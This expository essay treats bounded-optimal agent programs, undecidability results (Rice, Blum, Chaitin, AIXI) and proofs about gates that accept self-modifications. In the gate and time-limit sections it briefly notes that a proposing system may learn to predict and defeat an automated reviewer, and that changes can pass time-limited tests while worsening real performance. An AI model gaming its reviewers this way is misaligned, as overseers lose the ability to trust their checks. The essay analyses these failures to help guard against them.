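# The difficulty of finding or certifying a bounded-optimal agent program

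## What bounded optimality requires, and four questions about difficulty

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing power. An agent meets it by running the program that does best in a given class of environments, out of all the programs its machine can run. Eric Horvitz used the term in 1987, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defined it.

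Bounded optimality never requires the agent to do an impossible computation, because every candidate is a program that the machine can run. But whoever picks the program must choose from a great many candidates. Finding the best one, or proving that a given program is the best, may be much harder than any decision the agent will face. How much harder is a mathematical question whose answer depends on the machine, the environments and exactly what one is trying to do.

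### From the best move to the best program

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game before moving would choose the right move, but it would lose a tournament game on time. Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10^50 times too long to choose.

They distinguish four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent, such as the chess program, eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of a computation and the action that computation selects. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine.

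Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 under the name "type II rationality", means maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. In chess, the agent would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before time runs out. This does not solve the problem, because working out which positions those are is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original chess problem. As long as the agent optimizes one decision at a time, it is hard to see what could justify settling for a decent choice of positions instead of the best one.

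Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by optimizing over programs rather than over moves or lines of deliberation. A designer chooses those only indirectly, by writing a program that generates both, mostly in situations the designer will never see. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) goes further and denies that the notion of a rational action makes sense for a bounded system at all. He argues that one can only ask which configuration would do best on average over the decisions the system will face. The case for judging programs doesn't need this stronger claim, because it rests only on the fact that programs are what designers control. A chess position can have a best move even if no program on a given machine could find it in time.

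The formal definition starts from the architecture, M, which is the fixed machine. At each time step M takes the agent program l, the program's internal state and the latest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the action may be null, and the world moves on regardless. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. An environment E consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a filter that fixes what the agent perceives. Running l on M in E therefore produces one particular history of states. A utility function U assigns a number to that history, and this number is the value of the program, V(l, M, E). The utility function belongs to the designer and need not appear anywhere inside the agent. If the designer has a whole class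 of environments in mind, with a probability for each, V is the average over the class, weighted by those probabilities. With E now standing for the class, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where "argmax" means the l that makes V largest. Several programs may tie.

This formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because a program that thinks too long issues null actions in the meantime, and the resulting history has a low utility. Russell and Subramanian call an agent's behaviour feasible on M if some program in L_M produces it. They distinguish this from computability, which requires only that some program eventually give the right output. Feasibility also requires the output to arrive at the right moment, so far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable.

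### Four questions

"How hard is bounded optimality?" can mean at least four questions, which have different answers: whether a best program exists, how hard it is to find, how hard it is to evaluate a given program, and how hard it is to certify that no other program is better.

Whether a best program exists is the easy question. Suppose, as Russell and Subramanian do, that the chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 8 × 2^20 bytes, or 2^26 (67,108,864) bits, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million decimal digits. Most of these programs do not play legal chess, but each has some expected score under tournament conditions. A finite set of numbers has a largest member, so a best program exists. This argument uses no knowledge of chess, but it depends on the set of programs being finite. Suppose instead that an imaginary machine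 has unlimited time and memory, and that utility is the number a program prints before it halts. For every program that prints a number, another prints a number one larger, so no program is best.

The existence argument does not help a designer find the program. A machine with three bits of program memory has eight possible programs, and a designer can try them all. The same method would work in principle on the 8-megabyte machine, but it would take far too long. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program. Whether the search is hard depends on whether some method can avoid trying every program, and the number of candidates does not settle that. Sorting a list of a hundred names also means picking one arrangement out of an astronomical number, and computers do it almost instantly.

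Evaluation is the problem of computing V(l, M, E) for a given program l. A limit on running time makes this possible in principle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a very simple example, in which a program scores 1 if it halts within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. One can compute the score by running the program for T steps and checking the result. Without the limit, this method fails because a program still running after a billion steps might halt on the next one.

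Calculating an exact average score can take a great deal of computation even when it is possible in principle. If a hundred coin flips determine the environment, the class has 2^100 members, and calculating the exact average by simulation takes a run in each. In the chess example, the environment includes a population of human grandmasters. Nobody has a formal description of them, so a designer can only estimate the average score by playing games. After 10,000 independent games, the standard error of the average score is at most half a percentage point. That is precise enough for most purposes, but not for distinguishing two programs whose true scores differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and differences that small determine which program is optimal.

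Certifying that a program is optimal means showing that no other program does better, so a designer may find l_opt and have no way of knowing it. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about automated searches for neural-network designs. The resulting design is the best under that search process, with its templates, mutation rules and budget, but not necessarily the best of all possible designs. Certifying an optimum requires an upper bound that covers the programs nobody has tried. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) describes searches that produce such a bound while looking for small programs with a high F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. Throughout, they maintain a lower bound, which some program is known to reach, and an upper bound, which no program in the space can exceed. When the two bounds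 are equal, the search stops with a proven optimum. The spaces are small, though. One set of tests allowed at most three predicates per program, and parameters in at most two of them.

Evaluating one good program is enough to establish the lower number, but establishing the upper number requires an argument about all the other programs, so certification can remain infeasible long after evaluation has become routine. Russell and Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve in larger spaces of programs. They also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows the program a machine that is faster or larger by a constant factor.

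### Why the input must describe the machine

Finding the best chess program for one particular computer is trivial by the usual measure of computational difficulty. The answer is a fixed string of 67,108,864 bits, and a very simple program that only prints that string would run in a fraction of a second. The problem counts as trivial because such a program exists, even though nobody knows which program it is. The same is true of any single problem with a single answer.

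In the mathematical sense, difficulty is a property of a family of problems. Computer scientists measure it by how a method's running time grows as its input gets longer, so the input has to vary. In the design problem, the input describes a machine, an environment (or a class of them) and a utility function, and the output is a best or good enough program. A hardness proof shows that no single method solves every member of the family quickly.

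Even with such a proof, particular members and whole subfamilies may be easy. Russell and Subramanian, for example, compute best programs for a simple model of a mail-sorting machine. Difficulty also depends on how the input is written. An environment with 100 on-off switches has 2^100 states, but a page of rules may describe it completely. Relative to the length of the input, a method that takes time proportional to the number of states is fast if the input lists every state, but extremely slow if the input is the page of rules. To interpret a hardness result for agent design, one therefore needs to know how its author measured the length of the input.

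### Who pays for the search

The "original decision problem" here means choosing the best action in a given situation, such as the best move in a given chess position. Comparing its difficulty with that of the design problem needs care, because the two problems have different inputs and outputs and differ in who does the computing and when.

An agent solves the decision problem while the clock runs, so every step of the computation delays its action. The design problem is solved beforehand, and V(l, M, E) does not count the designer's work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of chess endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces left. He points out that building such a table and consulting it during play are different tasks, and that playing games is not the most efficient way to build one. Building the table takes a great deal of work, but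 it is done once, and the engine then looks up its answer in every later game. If the table is used in a million games, the building work per game is a millionth of the total. This moves the difficulty from the agent to the designer, who may have months and a larger computer where the agent has minutes.

An agent that learns or rewrites its own code does part of the search for a better program itself, while it acts. That search is part of l, so its delays appear in the history and it counts like any other computation under the definition. In their treatment of learning, Russell and Subramanian kept the learning algorithm outside the agent. They expected that an agent containing its learner, if its program was not large enough, would not settle into a stable best configuration and would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete.

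### Reductions, complexity classes and undecidability

Proofs about the design problem use terms from the theory of computation, which mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. The design problem asks for a program, but answers to yes-or-no questions are enough to find one. Suppose someone could always answer the question "Can M run a program worth at least v that begins with these bits?" We could ask it for various v, with no bits fixed, to narrow down the best attainable value. We could then ask whether any program of that value begins with 0, which settles the first bit, and continue this way through the memory. For the 8-megabyte machine this takes about 67 million questions, far fewer than the 2^(2^26) trials needed to test every program.

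A toy design problem can illustrate the main classes. The environment is a lock. The agent sees nothing and issues n actions, each 0 or 1. It receives utility 1 if the sequence satisfies a given logical formula with n variables, and 0 otherwise. The machine has room for n bits, so a program is a list of n actions.

Evaluating one program means substituting its n bits into the formula and computing the result. This problem is in P, the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Asking whether any program has value 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is in NP. If the answer is yes, anyone can confirm it in polynomial time given a short piece of evidence, here the bits of a program with value 1. Finding that evidence may be harder. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whose case opens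 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, asked the same kind of question about people who want their beliefs to be consistent. A full truth table for 140 logically independent beliefs has 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42.

Suppose a designer has a program of value 0 and wants to certify that it is the best. The designer has to show that no list opens the lock. This question is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence, which here is a single list that works. In this example, evaluation is easy, but search requires finding a satisfying assignment and certification requires proving that none exists.

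The next class up is written Σ2p and contains questions of the form "does some x work against every y?" One such question arises when the formula also includes variables that the environment sets at random and the agent cannot see. The question is whether some program has value 1, meaning that it opens the lock however those variables are set. Even checking a proposed program is now laborious, because it must open the lock for every setting. PSPACE is larger still and contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. An example is a game in which the agent and the environment take turns setting variables, each seeing the other's choices, and the question is whether some strategy of any size always opens the lock. An algorithm can answer this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, though the number of lines may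 be exponential.

The lock is also an example of a reduction, a translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Here the translation quickly turns any formula into a design problem. A fast method for the design problem would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, and through it for everything in NP, which makes the design problem NP-hard. To show that agent design is hard, one translates a known hard problem into agent design, not the other way around. Results of this kind assume that NP, or at least PSPACE, contains problems outside P. Most researchers believe that both do, but nobody has proved it for either.

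Undecidability needs no such assumption. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no always-halting program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that this problem is undecidable. Consider a program that goes through the odd numbers and stops when it finds one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether it stops. The answer for that one program is still either yes or no, just as the best chess program for one computer is a fixed string of bits, but the proof shows that no single method works for all programs. The proof also depends on allowing programs to run forever with unlimited memory. If the number of steps is limited, one can run the program up to the limit and see whether it stops.

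## Undecidability proofs for programs without resource limits

Turing's theorem concerns only whether a program stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that nearly every other question about what a program computes is also undecidable when programs have no time limit. Under certain assumptions, one such question is whether an agent program scores at least v. But a bounded-optimal program must also be fast enough and small enough for its machine, and Rice's theorem does not cover speed or length, so those properties need separate proofs.

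### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function that the program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never stops. "Outputs its input plus one", an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), is extensional, but "contains fewer than a thousand characters" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is that every nontrivial extensional property is undecidable.

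The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take any nontrivial extensional property, and suppose that some always-halting checker could tell which programs have it. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, run the same argument on the opposite property.) Since the property is nontrivial, some program b has it. Now someone asks whether a program a halts on an input i. Write a new program t that does the following with its own input n:

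1. Run a on i and throw away the result.
2. Run b on n and return the result.

If a halts on i, then t finishes its first step and computes the same function as b, so t has the property. If a never halts on i, then t never finishes its first step, whatever n is, so it computes the same function as the endless loop and lacks the property. Giving the text of t to the checker would therefore settle whether a halts on i. No program can do that for every a and i, so the checker can't exist. Writing t is quick, and the argument doesn't require running it.

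*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a stronger form, in which every such property is at least as hard as the halting problem or its complement, the problem of recognizing programs that never halt. In the first case, a designer may still be able to confirm a "yes" by waiting, because a program that halts will eventually be seen to halt, but no waiting time is long enough to confirm a "no".

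### When the theorem applies to an agent's score

Suppose a chess program plays one game, without a clock, against a fixed opponent that is also a program. A win scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Given a program that wins, we can modify it to run an arbitrary program a on an input i before its first move. The modified program wins if a halts on i, and otherwise never moves and scores 0. A method that always halts and correctly decides whether any given chess program wins this game would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

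This argument assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, that the score depends only on which moves a program makes and not on when it makes them, so the environment has to wait, and that some programs reach the score in question while others fall short. The third assumption holds in any interesting case, but Russell and Subramanian's definition drops the first two, since it limits the machine and doesn't make the environment wait for a slow program. With a chess clock, the modified program loses on time if a runs for too long, and playing the game to its end shows whether that happens.

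A clock removes the undecidability only if the game ends. Suppose an agent has unlimited lifetime and memory, and earns utility 1 if it ever presses a certain button. At each time step it simulates one more step of program a on input i, and it presses the button once a halts. The agent never overruns a time step, but computing its value still requires solving the halting problem.

Where all three assumptions hold, optimality is an extensional property as well. If some program reaches the maximum score and others do not, Rice's theorem implies that whether a given program is optimal is undecidable. This argument does not extend to bounded optimality, because two programs can compute the same function and still have different values, for example if one takes a second to find a move that takes the other a week. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that distinguish between such programs.

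Properties outside the theorem may be decidable or undecidable. An algorithm can check whether a program has fewer than a thousand characters, or whether it halts within a hundred steps on the input 0. Whether a program runs in polynomial time and whether it is the shortest program that does its job are both undecidable, for different reasons.

### Running time

*Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with an unlimited tape for memory. The result covers any class of time bounds that includes arbitrarily large constants.

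The proof turns any program H into a program t whose running time depends on whether H ever halts. Given an input of length n, t simulates H for n steps, then enters an infinite loop if H has halted and stops if it hasn't. So if H never halts, t runs in polynomial time, and if H does halt, t runs forever on every long enough input. A method for recognizing polynomial-time programs would tell these two cases apart and so solve the halting problem.

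Gajser remarks that a slight modification extends the proof to programs that always halt. This matters because programmers may already know that their programs stop and only want to know how fast they are. For polynomial time, one can replace the infinite loop with 2^n wasted steps and have t output 0 in every case. Then t always halts and computes the same function whether or not H halts, so Rice's theorem cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. But t runs in polynomial time in one case and exponential time in the other.

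Whether a program stays within a time limit can be undecidable even when the limit is given exactly. For machines with several tapes, Gajser showed that an algorithm can check whether a machine always halts within T(n) steps only if T(n) is smaller than n + 1 for some input length n. At that length, the machine has no time to read past the end of its input, so longer inputs can't change what it does and a finite number of tests is enough. A limit of five steps can therefore be checked by trying every input of up to five symbols, but a limit of n^2 + 1 steps can't, because n^2 + 1 is never smaller than n + 1.

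This rules out a general tool that determines whether an agent program's deliberation time stays reasonable as its problems get larger. It doesn't rule out measuring the time on the problems the agent will face, which V(l, M, E) depends on.

### Shortest programs

Program length matters for a bounded-optimal agent because the machine M has limited memory. A designer whose good program is slightly too large for M would like the shortest program with the same behaviour. Such a program always exists, because only finitely many programs are shorter than the original.

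An old argument about compilers shows that no general method can find the shortest program equivalent to a given one. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a perfect size-optimizing compiler would always produce the shortest possible translation. Given a program that reads and prints nothing, it would produce a single instruction that jumps back to itself if the program runs forever, and something else if the program halts. One could then find out whether any program halts on a given input by writing the input into the program, deleting the print statements, compiling the result and checking for that one-instruction loop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect size-optimizing compiler can exist. Computer scientists call this the full-employment theorem for compiler writers, because any correct compiler that always finishes leaves some program longer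 than it needs to be, and somebody can improve the compiler by adding that case.

Manuel Blum's 1967 work on the size of machines also shows that no program can recognize shortest programs, so a designer who found one by luck would have no general way to confirm it. If such a recognizer existed, it could be used to go through all programs in order and list the shortest ones. The list would be infinite because infinitely many different functions each have a shortest program. A new program could then follow the instruction "Find the first program on the list that is longer than a billion bits, and run it on the input." This program would consist of the listing routine, some fixed machinery and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write down. If the routine and machinery take a hundred thousand bits, the new program is far shorter than a billion bits, but it computes the same function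 as a program that was supposed to be the shortest. If the routine and machinery are too long for this, a number larger than a billion produces the same contradiction.

The argument works for any infinite list that a program can generate, complete or not. *Notes on random reals* (2012) has a version for programs that print a single string. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give a more general form of Blum's result, in which such a list always contains programs that are too long by any computable margin. For instance, some program on the list is longer than the square of the length of another program for the same function.

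Recognizing shortest programs is harder than the halting problem. Teutsch (2007), in *Noncomputable Spectral Sets*, cites Meyer's 1972 result that anyone who could recognize them could also solve the halting problem for machines that already have an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every ordinary halting question. Allowing finitely many mistakes makes the problem harder. Teutsch explains that an even stronger oracle is needed to decide whether any shorter program agrees with the given one on all but finitely many inputs.

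Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their functions. A formal system here is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and the result assumes that the system never proves a falsehood about which programs are shortest. A computer can generate every proof in the system one after another, so one can write a program that searches for a proof that some program longer than L bits is the shortest for its function, and then runs the program it finds. The length of this searching program is a constant that depends on the formal system, plus the roughly log L bits needed to write L. For large enough L, that total is less than L. If the search succeeded, the searching program would be a shorter program for the same function, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The search therefore never succeeds, so the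 system can prove minimality only for programs of at most L bits, of which there are finitely many.

Infinitely many programs are the shortest for their function, so all but finitely many of them can't be proved shortest in the system. A designer could have one of these programs and never be able to certify it. Stronger axioms raise the maximum length of a program that can be proved shortest, but they can't remove the limit, because the same argument applies to the new system with a larger constant.

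### Functions with no fastest program

Every computable function has a shortest program, even if nobody can recognize it. However, Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program, even if small differences in speed don't count.

His theorem applies to any reasonable measure of resources, such as time or memory. A measure counts as reasonable if a program's cost on an input is defined exactly when the program halts on it, and if one can always check whether the cost equals a given number. Choose any computable function r, however fast it grows. Then there is a computable function f such that, for every program i that computes f, another program j also computes f and

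cost of i on n ≥ r(cost of j on n)

for all but finitely many inputs n. If r(x) = 2^x, then the cost of j is at most the logarithm of the cost of i. A third program improves on j by the same amount, and the improvements never end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft give a proof that uses memory as the resource. They number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and choose a function h that grows fast enough that h(n) always exceeds r(h(n − 1)). They then define f one value at a time. To choose f(n), they look among the first n programs for the lowest-numbered program i that is not yet crossed out and that finishes on input n using less than h(n − i) units of memory. They set f(n) to that program's output plus 1 and cross the program out, because it cannot compute f. If there is no such program, they set f(n) to 0. Any program i that finishes using less than h(n − i) units on infinitely many inputs n is eventually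 crossed out. So if program i computes f, it needs at least h(n − i) units on all but finitely many inputs n.

The speed-up is possible because the allowance gets smaller as i gets larger. Computing f requires simulating other programs to see which get crossed out, and the low-numbered ones have the largest allowances. But only finitely many crossings-out involve the first k programs, so a program with a built-in table of those events can skip these simulations and needs at most h(n − k) units of memory. With k = i + 1, the new program beats program i, because it needs at most h(n − i − 1) units and h grows so fast that r(h(n − i − 1)) is still less than h(n − i).

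Writing the faster program requires knowing the table. No general method produces it, because one can't tell whether any more of the first k programs will be crossed out. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that other constructions can't avoid this, because no program can list programs for f so that every program for f has a much faster one on the list. Van Emde Boas's *Ten Years of Speedup* surveys this and related results on speed-ups that exist but can't be computed.

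Hartmanis and Hopcroft compare an extremely fast computer with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. For some functions the fast computer has no advantage, because for every program that computes the function on it, some program on the slow computer finishes sooner on all large enough inputs.

For agent design, the theorem means that on an unbounded machine there may be no best program to find, even when everyone agrees what the program should compute. But Hartmanis and Hopcroft also prove that many functions do have programs that no other program beats by more than a fixed factor. They add that people usually want answers for a limited range of inputs, and the speed-up may begin only beyond that range. An endless series of ever faster programs must also eventually outgrow any fixed memory, so the series stops on Russell and Subramanian's 8-megabyte machine.

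### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent defined as the best possible without reference to the machine that would run it. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could generate, gives each a positive weight and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but that its major drawback is that it is uncomputable. He also defined a limited version, AIXItl, that a computer can run.

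*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can implement AIXI, whichever programming language determines the weights it gives to environments. If a program could, some environment could run a copy of it to predict the agent's actions. Suppose this environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever after the agent first does anything else. The environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. As AIXI acts in it and receives no reward, the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero, while the expected reward from deviating stays at least w. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate from what AIXI would do, which is a contradiction.

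Leike and Hutter measure how far a problem is from being computable with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the oracles they require. Level 1 contains computable problems, for which a program gives the answer and stops. Level 2 contains limit-computable problems, for which a program keeps revising its answer and eventually gets as close to the right one as anyone likes, but never signals that it has done so. From level 3 upwards, even this is impossible without an oracle for the halting problem. The table gives the levels at which Leike and Hutter could place each agent. "Nearly optimal" means that the agent's expected reward is always within some fixed margin of the best possible.

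| Agent | Exactly optimal | Nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

These are upper bounds, and a better method might lower some of them. However, for some choices of programming language, even a nearly optimal AIXI with an unlimited lifetime is not limit computable under the original definition.

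Exact optimality is one level higher than near-optimality in every row because of ties. Increasingly accurate estimates will eventually show which of two unequal values is higher, but they can never confirm that two values are equal, however close they get. The choice between tied actions doesn't matter, but an agent with a fixed rule for ties has to know when there is one. A nearly optimal agent can stop estimating once the error is small enough and take whichever action looks better.

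The extra level in the third row comes from environments that may end. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime counted rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the environment continue with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Their revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the reward of 1. The revision also lowers nearly optimal AIXI to level 2.

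Leike and Hutter regard level 2 as the highest acceptable level for an ideal agent, because a program can still approximate anything at that level by running longer. The revised, nearly optimal AIXI meets this criterion. But the criterion is weak for a designer, who could stop the program after a year and have an answer but no way to know whether it is any good. The first row is more encouraging, since a nearly optimal agent is computable once its designer can describe the environment and the environment is sure to continue. That result doesn't extend to every planning problem with a known model. Leike and Hutter note that planning is undecidable in POMDPs, where the agent sees only signals of the state.

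### Restricted languages and finite machines

All these proofs concern methods that must work for every program in a general-purpose language, on a machine with unlimited memory. Each proof depends on being able to put an arbitrary computation inside an otherwise ordinary program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies Rice's theorem to properties such as being computable by an "intelligent moral machine", cautions that the theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular function has such a property. A designer who writes a chess program one component at a time may well be able to prove that it halts. Whether an agent can safely accept one proposed change to its own program raises similar issues.

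Restricting the programming language can make undecidable questions decidable. For example, Gajser (2013), in *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D*, gives an algorithm that checks whether a one-tape Turing machine always finishes within Cn + D steps on inputs of length n, where C and D are given whole numbers. Gajser also explains that no algorithm can check whether such a machine runs in linear time for some unspecified C and D. However, a one-tape machine that runs in linear time can recognize only patterns that a device with a fixed number of memory states could also recognize.

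Another option is a language in which every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts. Every program in such a language halts, so the halting problem disappears. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that a computer can list the shortest programs in the language, by adding a program to the list once it has found, for each shorter program, an input on which the two differ. But Blum's result about lists also applies to this list, so for some functions the shortest program in the restricted language is longer than the square of the length of a program in an unrestricted language. A designer whose chip has little memory might therefore have to choose between a program that is easy to reason about and one that fits in memory.

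On a finite machine, the halting problem is decidable without any restriction on the language. A machine whose state fits in b bits has at most 2^b states. If a program receives no further input and is still running after 2^b steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop forever. Running the program for 2^b steps therefore determines whether it halts. For a machine with 8 megabytes of memory in total, that is as many steps as the chess computer has possible programs, which is far too many to run.

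## Proofs about accepting a single change to a program

A designer who can't find the best program might settle for improving the current one. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same task whenever it considers a change. If there is no limit on how long programs can run, no automatic procedure can always tell whether a change is an improvement, even though this means comparing only two programs instead of comparing one program with all the others.

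### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues prove this for a very simple score. A program p has score J(p) = 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, however long that takes, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a procedure that takes p and a proposed replacement q, always halts and either accepts or rejects q. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

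Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete. To show that no gate is both, let p be a program that outputs 0. For any given gate, let q be the program that does the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0. If it rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The program q has to refer to its own text, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem allows any program to do.

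The same argument works for any extensional score that can take at least two values, such as the share of benchmark tasks a program solves. Here q behaves like a low-scoring program if the gate accepts q and like a high-scoring one if the gate rejects q.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is a nontrivial extensional property of q, so it is undecidable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the observation to a 2012 work by Wiedermann. Moser and colleagues claim to add a concrete program that defeats each gate, an extension to searching, and an account of which restrictions make a sound and complete procedure possible again.

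The concrete program adds less than it seems to. The usual proofs of Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, combined, also produce for each checker a specific program that has the property exactly when the checker reports that it doesn't. Still, the explicit version makes a practical danger easier to see. The program q defeats the gate by predicting its decision, and a system that writes proposals for an automated reviewer may learn to do the same. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but it doesn't make the gate correct.

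Every gate must be wrong about infinitely many pairs of programs, because a designer could fix finitely many mistakes with a table of exceptions. But the theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are among the proposals an agent will receive. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

### Searching a list, and flipping coins

A searcher receives p and the code of a program that generates a list of proposals, and it must return a proposal that improves on p if the list contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that every searcher that always halts fails on some list. Rice's theorem doesn't cover the searcher's task, which seems easier than a gate's because a searcher doesn't have to judge every proposal.

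Let p again be a program that outputs 0. The list begins with a program q, and every later entry is p. When q runs, it runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returned q and 1 if it didn't. If the searcher returns q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. Otherwise q scores 1, and the searcher has either returned p, which doesn't improve on itself, or returned nothing and missed the only improvement on the list.

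Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. An ordinary program could run the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, of which there are finitely many because the gate always halts, and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. If the program accepted q whenever this probability was at least 1/2, it would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which is impossible.

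### Limits that make the comparison decidable

These proofs fail if the score counts an output of 1 only when it arrives within T steps. If the searcher also considers only the first B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one, it can run p for T steps, then generate and run each proposal in turn, and return the first one with a higher score. With 100 proposals and a limit of a million steps for each generation and each run, this takes at most 201 million steps of simulation. Under these limits the searcher always finds an improvement if there is one, and never returns a proposal that isn't an improvement.

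The self-referential program q no longer works. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, q first has to run the searcher. But the searcher simulates q for up to T steps, so q runs out of time before it gets the answer. It scores 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of time steps, finitely many actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions a program can compute. If the agent's program takes too long over a step, a default action replaces its choice, much like the null action in Russell and Subramanian's definition. Under these conditions, a computer can calculate the exact expected reward of any program and so decide which of two programs is better. This may still take far too long, since with 10 possible observations and 20 time steps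 there can be 10^20 histories to add up.

The assumption about fractions matters because approximations can't confirm that two values are equal. For AIXI, exact optimality is harder to compute than near-optimality for the same reason. A gate can avoid this problem by accepting a change only when the approximation shows a gain above a fixed margin, but it will then reject smaller improvements.

### Improvements under a time limit that make things worse

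A time-limited score can also be misleading. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise a program's time-limited score but lower the score it would get with unlimited time. Suppose there are six tasks, and a program's score is the number it solves. The first program, p0, solves all six, but only after the time limit. Each change lets the program solve one task within the limit but makes it fail at another, however long it runs.

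| Program | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Failed | Score with the limit | Score without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A sound and complete gate for the time-limited score accepts all three changes. This doesn't require tricking the gate, and none of the programs refers to it.

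Whether the changes do harm depends on why there is a limit. If the agent faces a real deadline, late answers are worthless and p3 is the best of the four programs. The changes do harm when the limit is there only to shorten testing and the agent will have more time in use. Retesting the programs with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this periodically. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

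### The Gödel machine

A designer can also give up completeness and accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, much as proof-carrying code requires proofs of simpler properties. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs running side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and the other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's software would raise its expected utility.

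The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function, which takes into account the resources that computation uses. It tries programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. In phase i, a program with prior probability P runs for at most 2^i × P steps. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets at most one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a record of the machine's observed state, so they can't produce an invalid proof.

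The machine rewrites itself once it has a proof that switching to a particular new program at a particular time gives higher expected utility than keeping its current one. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine can prove this without calculating either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time it takes to make the change.

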